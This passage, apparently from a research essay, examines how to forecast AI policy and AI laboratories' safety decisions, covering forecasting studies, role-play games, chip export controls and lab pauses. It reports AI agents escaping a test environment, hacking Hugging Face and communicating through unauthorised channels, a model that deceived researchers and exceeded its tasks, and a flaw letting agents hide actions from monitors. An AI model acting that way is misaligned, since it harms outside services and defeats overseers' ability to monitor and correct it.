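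Training modestly improved accuracy in a study cited by fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of the research. Untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing, and those with an hour's training were 41% more accurate. If random guessing means always saying 50%, these figures correspond to Brier scores of 0.160 and 0.148. fp21 adds that accurate forecasters tended to know more about current events, do better on cognitive tests and revise their forecasts more often, but that specialising in a region did not help.

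People with access to classified information also did no better than outsiders. This is encouraging for anyone forecasting a secretive government, but the tournament's questions were about events the public could soon verify, so they did not test whether outsiders can work out what officials said in a closed meeting.

*Predicting The Past* (2025), which Tetlock co-wrote, proposes a way to test that. Historians would state what they think happened during a gap in the record, and researchers would check their answers when documents were discovered or declassified. A forecaster could do the same with an AI laboratory, for example by estimating the probability that its internal emails will show that the board discussed delaying a model. A lawsuit might make those emails public years before an archive would.

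Expertise may help more with slow changes. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock collected forecasts for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues caution that the specialists' success could be a fluke.

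### Theorists, models and their baselines

Many unitary-actor forecasts draw on neorealism, which explains states' behaviour mainly by the distribution of power among them. Tetlock (2024) argues in *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* that a neorealist's forecasting record is weak evidence of whether neorealism is true, because theories describe what happens when other things are equal, which they almost never are in world politics. The record is still useful to a policymaker deciding how far to trust the neorealist's advice.

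Even past predictions can be hard to score. In 1990 the neorealist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war. The Western and Central European powers did not fight one another again, but *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* points out that his prediction was conditional on American and Soviet forces leaving the centre of the continent. The Americans stayed, so the condition was not met. Someone who predicts an AI race "unless states coordinate" could similarly explain the absence of a race by saying that states coordinated. If forecasters also gave a probability for the condition, that probability could be scored whether or not the condition was met.

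Bueno de Mesquita agrees with Tetlock that experts forecast badly, but argues that explicit models do better. Tetlock had objected that a 90% success rate means little if the forecasts are as easy as predicting no rain in Phoenix, and that simple averages or extrapolation might do as well. Bueno de Mesquita (2010) replied in *Judging Judgment* by listing difficult questions that analysts had used his models to answer, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran. He adds that journals had accepted or published hundreds of forecasts before the outcomes were known.

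He also tested his newer model against a forecast of no change. Using only data from 1980, the model predicted how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008, on a scale from 0 to 100. The no-change forecast had smaller errors on average in the 1980s, and the model had smaller errors after 1990.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Bueno de Mesquita ran the test after communism had collapsed and many countries had become more democratic, so he was predicting events that had already happened. A rule that moved every country slightly towards democracy each year might also have beaten the no-change forecast. On the EU disputes, his newer model was only about as accurate overall as a salience-weighted average. Beating individual experts is therefore a low standard compared with beating an average.

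Tetlock and Bueno de Mesquita also disagree about a newspaper contest. Financial Times readers chose a number between 0 and 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won a prize. If everyone else guesses at random, the average is 50 and the best answer is 33. If everyone works that out, the best answer is 22, and repeating the reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium. According to Tetlock, the actual answer was about 18, which he takes as evidence that real people don't reason as far as game theory assumes. Bueno de Mesquita replies that readers were playing a different game, because they wanted to avoid sharing their chance of the prize with everyone who answered 0. Forecasters may likewise misjudge how far ahead officials think or which game they are playing.

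### Acting out a conflict

Kesten Green, who had challenged the 90% figure, tested game theorists in a study published in 2002. He wrote disguised descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a protest by artists who had occupied a museum. Participants had to pick the actual decision from a short list. In the role-plays, each person played someone in the dispute and negotiated with the others, and the group's decision counted as its forecast.

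| Method | Participants | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 933 | 158 | 64% |

Guessing would have been right a little more than a quarter of the time, so the students' judgement added almost nothing.

Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong later tested structured analogies on eight conflicts. In this method, an expert lists similar past cases, rates how similar each one is, and notes which possible decision its outcome matches. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so the expert cannot override the analogies with a hunch. fp21 reports 46% accuracy, against 32% for unaided judgement. Accuracy reached 60% for experts who had several analogies and direct experience of the closest one.

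To forecast whether voluntary AI testing will become compulsory, an expert might list earlier voluntary safety schemes for cars, chemicals and aircraft, then record which of them became compulsory and how soon. This takes much less work than role-play and does not require knowing who attends which meeting. But an expert who remembers only the schemes that led to laws will overestimate the chance that AI testing will do the same.

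Role-play's advantage seems to come from the interaction between participants. In a 2011 study, Green and Armstrong asked people only to imagine themselves in each party's position. Across nine conflicts, students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, compared with 60% for groups that acted the conflicts out. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) attribute the difference to how hard it is to work out alone how several people with conflicting goals will respond to one another.

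The results rest on only a few conflicts, and the researchers chose them. The 158 role-play forecasts covered six cases, or about 26 per case, and groups working from the same description will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 26 forecasts for each case are equivalent to

26 / (1 + 25 × 0.3) = 3.1

independent ones, or about 18 in total. The margin of error around 64% would then be about 22 percentage points instead of 7. Comparisons between the methods are somewhat safer, because all of them faced the same conflicts.

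Disguising the conflicts prevents participants from remembering what happened, but it also prevents specialists from using knowledge they would normally apply. An expert on Congress, for example, cannot use what she knows about a senator whose identity is hidden. The person writing the description may also know the outcome and emphasise the facts that turned out to matter. Both problems could make role-play look better, relative to experts, than it would be in a live forecast.

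The organiser of a role-play about a live decision also has to know whom to include. A role-play in May 2026 about Trump's testing order would probably have left out David Sacks, who was no longer an official. Role-play used about six people for each forecast, and one group's decision gives an outcome rather than a probability. If seven of ten groups approved the order, a forecaster might start from 70% and move towards 50%, because the groups' errors are correlated.

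### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. An early version had eight roles, including the presidents of the United States and China and the chief executives of Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games of a later version, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

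Two of the four teams represent governments and two represent technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides which AI technologies to research. It can keep these choices secret. Once every team has chosen, a facilitator decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll usually determines whether that AI is safe.

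In many of the games, companies raced one another, governments reacted late, and teams stole research through cyberattacks. Players sometimes agreed to slow down, but at least one team usually broke the agreement. Taiwan came up often but did not decide the result.

These patterns are not evidence of how governments will behave, because the rules helped to produce several of them.

| Recurring outcome | How the game encourages it |
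|---|---|
| Companies move faster than regulation | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| China nationalises AI companies more easily than the United States | American attempts have to pass extra checks, such as opposition in Congress |
| Teams break agreements to slow down | The facilitator asks each team in secret whether it will comply |
| Teams steal research | Cyber power is a resource, and teams can attack in secret |

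If a rule makes an outcome likely, that outcome would occur as regularly in 430 games as in 43, so repeated play adds no evidence that the rule is realistic. A designer could still defend each rule, but only with the evidence that persuaded them it was realistic.

The players also came mostly from circles already interested in AI risk, and nearly half the games took place in Britain. Three facilitators ran all 43 games. They also helped design the rules and write the paper, and they regularly shared lessons with one another. They completed written records for only 17 of the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations.

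Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company repeatedly planned their moves together, although nobody had told them to. They may have been making the mistake Robert Jervis described, of assuming that foreign governments are more coordinated than they are. Chinese officials playing the same roles might have argued with each other, so the pattern doesn't necessarily support treating China as a single actor.

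The game can still reveal possibilities that a forecaster has missed, such as a company secretly breaking a promise to its own government. To find out whether it also improves forecasts, researchers could ask players to estimate the probabilities of real decisions before and after a game, and compare their scores with those of people who had not played. They could also change one rule at a time to see which outcomes still occur.

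Shorter exercises are closer to the conditions Green tested. RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises since 2025 in which participants play senior officials responding to a sudden AI crisis. Because each exercise covers one crisis and a limited set of decisions, its results could at least be compared roughly with a later real event. But the usual purpose of such games is to find weaknesses in a government's plans, and a forecaster cannot infer from those weaknesses which option the president will choose.

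### Language models as officials and forecasters

Language models can play officials far more cheaply than people can, so an analyst could run the same crisis a thousand times. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed on many choices but differed significantly on individual actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to its choices.

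Those models are now old, but the last result shows that newer ones would have to do better at simulating officials with different goals, which a disaggregated model needs. If a simulated security adviser and a simulated commerce secretary make the same choice despite different instructions, the simulation is effectively a unitary-actor model.

An analyst could also get a different forecast by changing which language model plays the president. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested several models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios and found that some recommended escalation much more readily than others. Neither study compared the models' choices with a real government's decision in the same situation.

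Past decisions are a poor test of a language model's forecasts because its training data may include reports of what happened. A model trained on news from June 2026 could "predict" that Trump would cancel the May signing by repeating those reports. Researchers would have to use a model whose training data ended before the decision and block its access to later documents, or record forecasts of future decisions and wait for the outcomes.

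Language models have a better record when researchers ask them directly for probabilities. According to fp21, the combined forecasts of 12 models scored about as well as the human crowd in a 2023 competition on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. An AI system came eighth in a 2025 Metaculus contest, although most of its opponents were amateurs and it benefited from forecasting early and often.

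ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions that nobody can yet answer, so language models cannot rely on remembered answers. In October 2025 superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on it, and the best language model had 0.101. The institute projected that the models would catch up around the end of 2026, so the gap may already have closed. Asking a good language model directly is therefore another quick way to get a forecast that an explicit model should beat, although scores on general questions do not measure how well a language model predicts AI policy.

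### Resolved forecasts about AI policy

Few scores have been published for forecasts about AI policy alone. Platforms such as Metaculus have resolved questions about AI laws, but an overall score combines these with questions about elections, wars and economics. Suppose a platform has a Brier score of 0.15 on 490 other questions and 0.35 on ten about AI policy, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. Its overall score would be 0.154, so almost nobody would notice the poor AI policy forecasts.

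Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, have the same limitation. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi studied one that ran in 2023 and 2024, and say their work is the first evidence of how accurately a real-money market forecasts geopolitical events. Even if that market's forecasts were accurate, this would not show that bettors understand how a White House adviser or an AI laboratory's board makes decisions.

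The Forecasting Research Institute has published results on a related subject, AI progress. In 2022 it asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about long-term risks and nearer events, including whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this an average probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. The squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.95 for the superforecasters' average and 0.84 for the experts', both close to the worst possible score of 1.

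One question cannot show who forecasts better, but the miss matters for policy forecasts too. Suppose someone correctly estimates that Congress would act within a year of a certain AI capability appearing, but expects the capability in 2032. If it appears in 2026, their predicted date for a new law will be years too late, even though they were right about how quickly Congress would act. A platform could separate the two kinds of error by asking one question about when the capability will appear and another about how the government will respond if it does.

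### Predicting a country's approach from statistics

A forecaster could also ignore officials and look for national characteristics that go with a particular kind of AI policy. In *Destined for Balance?*, Sun and Chen (2025) asked whether income per person, AI research capacity and the level of ethical risk could explain how centralised AI policy was in the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia. In a centralised approach the national government holds most of the power over AI policy, and in a decentralised one it shares that power with local governments, companies and others.

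Their method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, gives each country a score between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs to a group, such as high-income states. A country's score for a combination of groups is the lowest of its separate scores, so one that scores 0.9 for high income and 0.6 for strong research scores 0.6 for having both. The researchers then look for combinations that regularly accompany a particular approach.

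| Combination | Approach it tends to accompany |
|---|---|
| High income and strong research capacity | More decentralised |
| High income and weak research capacity | More centralised |
| Weak research capacity and relatively high ethical risk | More centralised |

Income and research capacity mattered more than ethical risk. But eight countries are very few for three explanatory factors. If each factor is either high or low, there are eight possible combinations, as many as there are countries, so an analyst can find a pattern in almost any set of results. Sun and Chen also tested their explanation on the same eight countries they had used to develop it, so they did not show that it would work for other countries.

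Some of the measures also overlap. The study counts open AI models as a sign of decentralisation and AI systems developed in a country as a sign of research capacity. A country with many AI companies will tend to score highly on both, whatever its government does. The measure of ethical risk depends partly on which incidents governments choose to report.

A better test would use countries outside the original eight. Researchers could calculate forecasts for South Korea, Japan and Britain from their income and research capacity, then ask people who had not seen the forecasts to rate each country's approach. The benchmark could be a simple rule, such as predicting that each country will take the same approach as the country closest to it in income.

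Even a successful test would help forecast a country's general approach more than its next decision. American income and research capacity hardly changed when Trump repealed Biden's order on AI safety, so a forecast based on them would have been the same the day before and the day after. National statistics could still give forecasters a starting probability for a country whose officials they know little about, which they would revise when a new leader took office or a draft law appeared.

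## How AI laboratories act on safety

AI laboratories are much smaller than governments, and a chief executive can overrule most people in the laboratory. But laboratories also contain groups with different aims, so forecasters face the same choice as with governments between a unitary-actor model and a disaggregated one. Several decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023 provide a small test of both models.

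### What each model predicts

A company that cares only about profit will delay a model for safety reasons if

Δp × L > D,

where Δp is how far the delay reduces the probability of a serious incident, L is what such an incident would cost the company, and D is the profit it loses by waiting. Suppose a month's delay costs $2 billion and reduces the probability of an incident by two percentage points. The company then waits only if an incident would cost it more than $100 billion. If it expects to bear $60 billion of the damage and leave the rest to others, it releases the model. A narrow escape might convince it that the delay would reduce the risk by five points. The threshold would fall to $40 billion, and the same company would wait.

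For a company that mainly wants to beat its rivals, D also includes the ground it would lose to them by pausing. It should therefore pause for less time, unless its rivals pause too.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies spend too little on resilience because they pay for it while others get most of the benefit, and that they resist fixed triggers for action, which limit managers' freedom. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes an opposing incentive. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in it. If he is right, a profit-seeking company will adopt safety measures that job candidates can see.

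A forecaster using a disaggregated model starts with the groups inside the company.

| Group | What it tends to want | How it can affect a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | A lead over rivals, control of the company | Sets budgets and release dates |
| Directors | Whatever the company's charter requires | Can dismiss the chief executive |
| Safety staff | More testing and security | Report bad test results, warn outsiders, resign |
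| Product teams | Early release | Control much of the work and the revenue |
| Investors | A high return | Withhold money or computing power |
| Other employees | Interesting work, valuable shares | Threaten to leave together |

On this view, a company's conduct can change sharply when one group gains influence, even if the risk and the competition stay the same.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

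On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within five days he had agreed to return.

Before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, outsiders knew that it belonged to a non-profit and could dismiss him without asking investors. Three directors had left that year, reducing the board from nine members to six, so four votes would be enough. But ChatGPT was a great success, and employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. A forecaster who treated OpenAI as a single profit-seeking actor would have given the dismissal almost no chance. Studying the board would have shown that a dismissal was possible, but the forecaster would have needed to know the directors' private opinions to call it likely.

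Altman's return was easier to predict than his dismissal. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. By 20 November a forecaster could have counted the signatures and concluded that the board would have to give way. The unitary-actor model pointed to the same result, because the company would have lost most of its value without its staff. Only the dismissal therefore helps to choose between the two models, and it supports the disaggregated one.

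In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which found that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not dismissed him over product safety or the pace of development. Many commentators had assumed that directors worried about safety were trying to stop a chief executive who was moving too fast. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said in May 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In 2025 Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, and that he had waited to act until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. A forecaster who correctly identified the factions could therefore still have misjudged why they disagreed.

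The non-profit still appoints the directors after a restructuring in October 2025, and Altman is still chief executive.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy and promised in it to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

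The October 2024 version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Mengesha describes this clause as a relaxation of the company's commitments. A forecaster who had read the clause and assumed Anthropic was trying to keep up with its competitors could have predicted that the pledge would weaken as competition grew.

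The disaggregated model led to a less definite forecast. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company had recruited many people who shared their concerns, so a forecaster might have expected enough resistance to save the pledge. But the leadership writes the policy, and employees who believed that Anthropic had to stay at the frontier to influence the industry could have supported the change. Outsiders still know little about the internal debate, so this case favours the unitary-actor model mainly because forecasters needed less information to use it.

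### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI said the agents had been running with reduced safeguards and had communicated through unauthorised channels.

Before the incident, the large laboratories had firmly promised in their safety policies to halt work or withhold a model if the required safeguards were missing. OpenAI was also releasing models quickly. Both forecasting models implied a short pause. Under the unitary-actor model, OpenAI would pause the work most likely to cause another incident, fix the weaknesses and resume as soon as it could. Under the disaggregated model, security and safety staff would gain influence for a while, until product teams and investors pushed back.

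| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| Early September | Released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model |
| Late September | Paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access, and cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
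| 1 October | Resumed training |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the August measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

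OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra may not show that the company put safety ahead of profit. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Business customers would not want such a model, so a company that cared about safety only because it affected sales might have made the same choice. OpenAI also had a replacement on sale within two months.

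A better test would be a model that customers loved but safety staff considered dangerous. If OpenAI withheld such a model for a long time while rivals sold similar ones, ordinary quality control could not explain the decision.

OpenAI disclosed in August that before the incident it had not monitored every training run in which models could use tools. In October, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI systems, reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). None of these disclosures shows who inside the company argued for or against the pauses, which a forecaster would need to know to tell the models of its behaviour apart.

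OpenAI resumed on 1 October, but this became public only on 23 October. Someone who said on 10 October that it was probably still paused would have been wrong and could not have found out for another 13 days.

### Anthropic slows down without a pledge

Anthropic also paused some work that summer. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it explained that August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Like OpenAI's pauses, these came after the company's own models had escaped from tests.

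The measures Amodei announced on 30 November are more surprising because he says no incident caused them. Anthropic postponed its next training run until January and, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow.

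In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, Amodei's company, was winning the race and preparing to go public, and that nobody should leave the pace of AI to such a company. A forecaster who believed Amodei would have expected a delay, while one who judged him by Anthropic's financial interests would probably have expected little action beyond the essay.

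The February policy is a possible clue because it still allowed a pause when Anthropic had a significant lead. But the size of any lead was debatable by late November, because OpenAI had just released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work.

Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors, which would make 14 days a compromise between groups. A company acting as a single decision-maker might also choose 14 days, because it would fall less far behind during a long wait if its rivals had to wait too. A law that required every company to wait 60 days would help to distinguish these explanations. Anthropic should accept it without complaint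 if it had been worried only about losing ground, whereas investors who simply wanted quick releases should still object.

The delay is not good evidence that Anthropic's leaders care about safety unless they gave something up by delaying. Suppose a purely profit-seeking company would postpone a training run and cite safety 5% of the time, and a company whose leaders also value safety for its own sake would do so 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises a 50% probability that the leaders value safety to 80%. But chips can arrive late, and a company can present a delay it could not avoid as a precaution. If allowing for such delays raised the 5% to 15% and left the 20% unchanged, the probability would rise only to 57%. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, might be able to check the original schedule to see whether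 the delay was avoidable.

### Reputation, liability and fear of regulation

The unitary-actor model can explain all of these pauses if L includes the customers a laboratory would lose after an incident, the lawsuits it would face and the legislation that might follow. Laboratories do worry about all three, but including them helps with forecasting only if they point to a particular decision before it is made.

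OpenAI's August pause had precedents among companies testing self-driving cars. Uber stopped its road tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Cruise suspended its driverless service in October 2023 after a car dragged an injured woman, although California had already withdrawn its permits. A forecaster in June 2026 could have used these cases to predict that a laboratory whose AI harmed outsiders would pause the work responsible. They would have been a poor guide to the length of the pause, since Uber took about nine months to return to public roads and OpenAI paused the affected training for two weeks.

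Fear of regulation alone cannot explain Anthropic's November delay. Both companies faced the same Congress and courts, but OpenAI released a new model on 17 November while Anthropic was holding models back. Their finances differed, since Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and OpenAI was still raising money, but that difference could be used to explain either outcome. One could argue that Anthropic could wait because it already had its money, but if Anthropic had rushed ahead and OpenAI had paused, one could have argued just as easily that a listed company must please its shareholders.

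Liability is also an ambiguous sign of how cautious a laboratory will be. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Anthropic's share prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors. The company's lawyers may expect lawsuits and urge caution, or the warning may protect the company from investors' claims and make caution less necessary.

The timing of Anthropic's next training run will be evidence of why the company delayed it. If the main reason is fear of regulation, Anthropic should start training soon after a strict bill fails, even if its security work is behind schedule. Amodei, however, has said the delay will last beyond January if he is not satisfied with progress on safety. Some of this evidence should be public within months.

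### Whether published commitments predict conduct

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found enough evidence in its own publications up to the end of 2024 that it had kept that part of the commitment, and 0 otherwise.

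| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher. So did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, whose members all scored at least 60%.

A company could keep a commitment and still score zero if it published no evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason not to disclose how they guard their weights. The scores therefore reflect both what companies did and how much of it they disclosed. A company that did 80% of what it promised and published evidence for 60% of that would score 48%, slightly below the 50% for a company that did half and published evidence for all of it. The study also cannot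 show what the companies would have done without the commitments, since many already tested their models.

OpenAI had the highest score in the study, and 18 months later its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face incident. None of the study's indicators covered whether a company monitored its agents during training, so the incident does not contradict the study. But the score would have misled a forecaster who used it as a general measure of caution.

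AI laboratories have a mixed record of keeping promises that require them to give something up. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, saying the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI disbanded it. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge before the pledge had ever stopped a training run. It has done better on embedded evaluators, which it promised in September 2026 and had begun working with by November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that the laboratories are giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

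Published policies may predict inexpensive routines, such as testing a model before release, better than they predict an expensive pause. Forecasters could check this by recording each promise, its estimated cost and its deadline, then counting how many the company kept. They should also note the exceptions a policy allows, because the October 2024 exception clause predicted Anthropic's next decision better than its pledge did.

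According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, alongside the scaling policy it uses in practice. Forecasters may find the legal framework more useful for predicting what the company will do if a regulator is checking, while the voluntary policy may better reflect what its leaders intend.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Most evidence about laboratories comes from the companies themselves. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes its abilities, test results and safeguards. Even an accurate card can leave open whether the safeguards work. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute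 could not properly test the final version. A forecaster can give more weight to bad news in a card than to good news, because a company has less reason to invent it.

Employees sometimes disclose information that the cards omit. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, several employees worried that leaders would put growth before safety, and some doubted that development should continue at all. This is direct evidence of disagreement, but the sources are a tiny share of the two companies' thousands of employees, and those who talk to reporters are likely to be the most worried.

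Anthropic's leadership had probably decided on the delay before the report appeared, although the same worries among staff could have influenced it privately. The report came out only six days before Anthropic announced the delay, but training should have started in November, and Amodei says the pause had already helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that Amodei, chief scientists and co-founders also signed. The statement suggests that many people in the industry would accept a slowdown that also bound their rivals, as the race models predict. Because leaders signed too, it is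 poor evidence of a split between them and their staff. Critics complained that the signatories were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

The 2023 letter by OpenAI employees was more useful for forecasting than "Pacing the Frontier" because it stated a demand and a penalty for refusing it, and nearly the whole company signed it. "Pacing the Frontier" did not commit anyone to resign or refuse work, so a forecaster could not infer from it what any laboratory would do if the US government ignored the request.

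An employee gives up more by resigning than by signing an open letter, but people leave for many reasons, and their silence may mean little. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Suppose that 40% of people leaving a company with serious safety problems would complain publicly, and that nobody would complain at a company without them. Ten silent departures would then be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.006, times as likely at a company with serious problems as at one without, which almost rules out serious problems. If the agreements reduced the 40% to 5%, this likelihood ratio would be 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and the silence would be very weak evidence.

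Court exhibits come closest to an internal record. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission. The case produced Sutskever's testimony and extracts from the private diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk's lawyers quoted diary lines about money and control, and OpenAI responded by publishing the surrounding passages, which it said changed their meaning. Sutskever acknowledged under oath that much of his memo relied on what another executive, Mira Murati, had told him, and that he had not checked it with others involved. His testimony is therefore much stronger evidence of what he believed when he voted to dismiss Altman than of what Altman had done.

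## Government decisions on AI tested against the models

Governments have made enough decisions on AI since 2022 for a rough test of the unitary-actor, organisational-process and governmental-politics models, although no court case has yet exposed a government's deliberations on AI the way Musk's lawsuit exposed OpenAI's.

The fairest evidence is a forecast that someone published before the decision. Few such forecasts exist, and the two clearest are a think tank's judgement in the first half of 2026 that international cooperation on AI was nearly impossible, and a prediction market's odds on how soon an American ban would end. The next best evidence is a speech, law or deadline that was already public and that a forecaster could have used to predict the decision. Everything else, including most of what the press has revealed about who argued for what, can only be used for retrodiction, which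 means explaining a decision after it is known.

### Chip controls under Biden

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

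A forecaster who assumed the whole government shared Sullivan's aim would have predicted this rule. The prediction was fairly easy, because Commerce had already told the chip designer Nvidia in August that its two best AI chips would need licences. The forecaster could also have predicted from the same aim that Commerce would extend the rule, as it did in October 2023, to cover the slower chips Nvidia had designed to comply with it.

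But Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell below the new limits, and the administration let the company sell it in China for the rest of Biden's term. Someone using the organisational-process model would have expected this, because Commerce wrote its limits as technical thresholds and revised them about once a year, which gave Nvidia time to design a chip for each version. The unitary-actor model correctly predicted the direction of policy, but the organisational-process model better predicted its pace and gaps. The governmental-politics model predicted that companies' objections would weaken the rules, but there is little sign that they did before 2025.

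### The H20 and H200 reversals

Under President Trump, policy stopped moving in one direction.

| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Rule extended to Nvidia's slower versions | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on the memory chips that AI systems need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden's limits on chip exports to most of the world | Tighter |
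| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump administration drops Biden's worldwide limits | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales may resume | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the more powerful H200, with a 25% cut for the government | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for advanced chips going to five other countries | Tighter |

Someone who always predicted that the next move would go the same way as the last would have been right six times out of eight. The score depends on which decisions are counted, but any model of chip policy should beat a rule this simple. To do so, it has to predict at least one of the two reversals, in May 2025 and November 2026.

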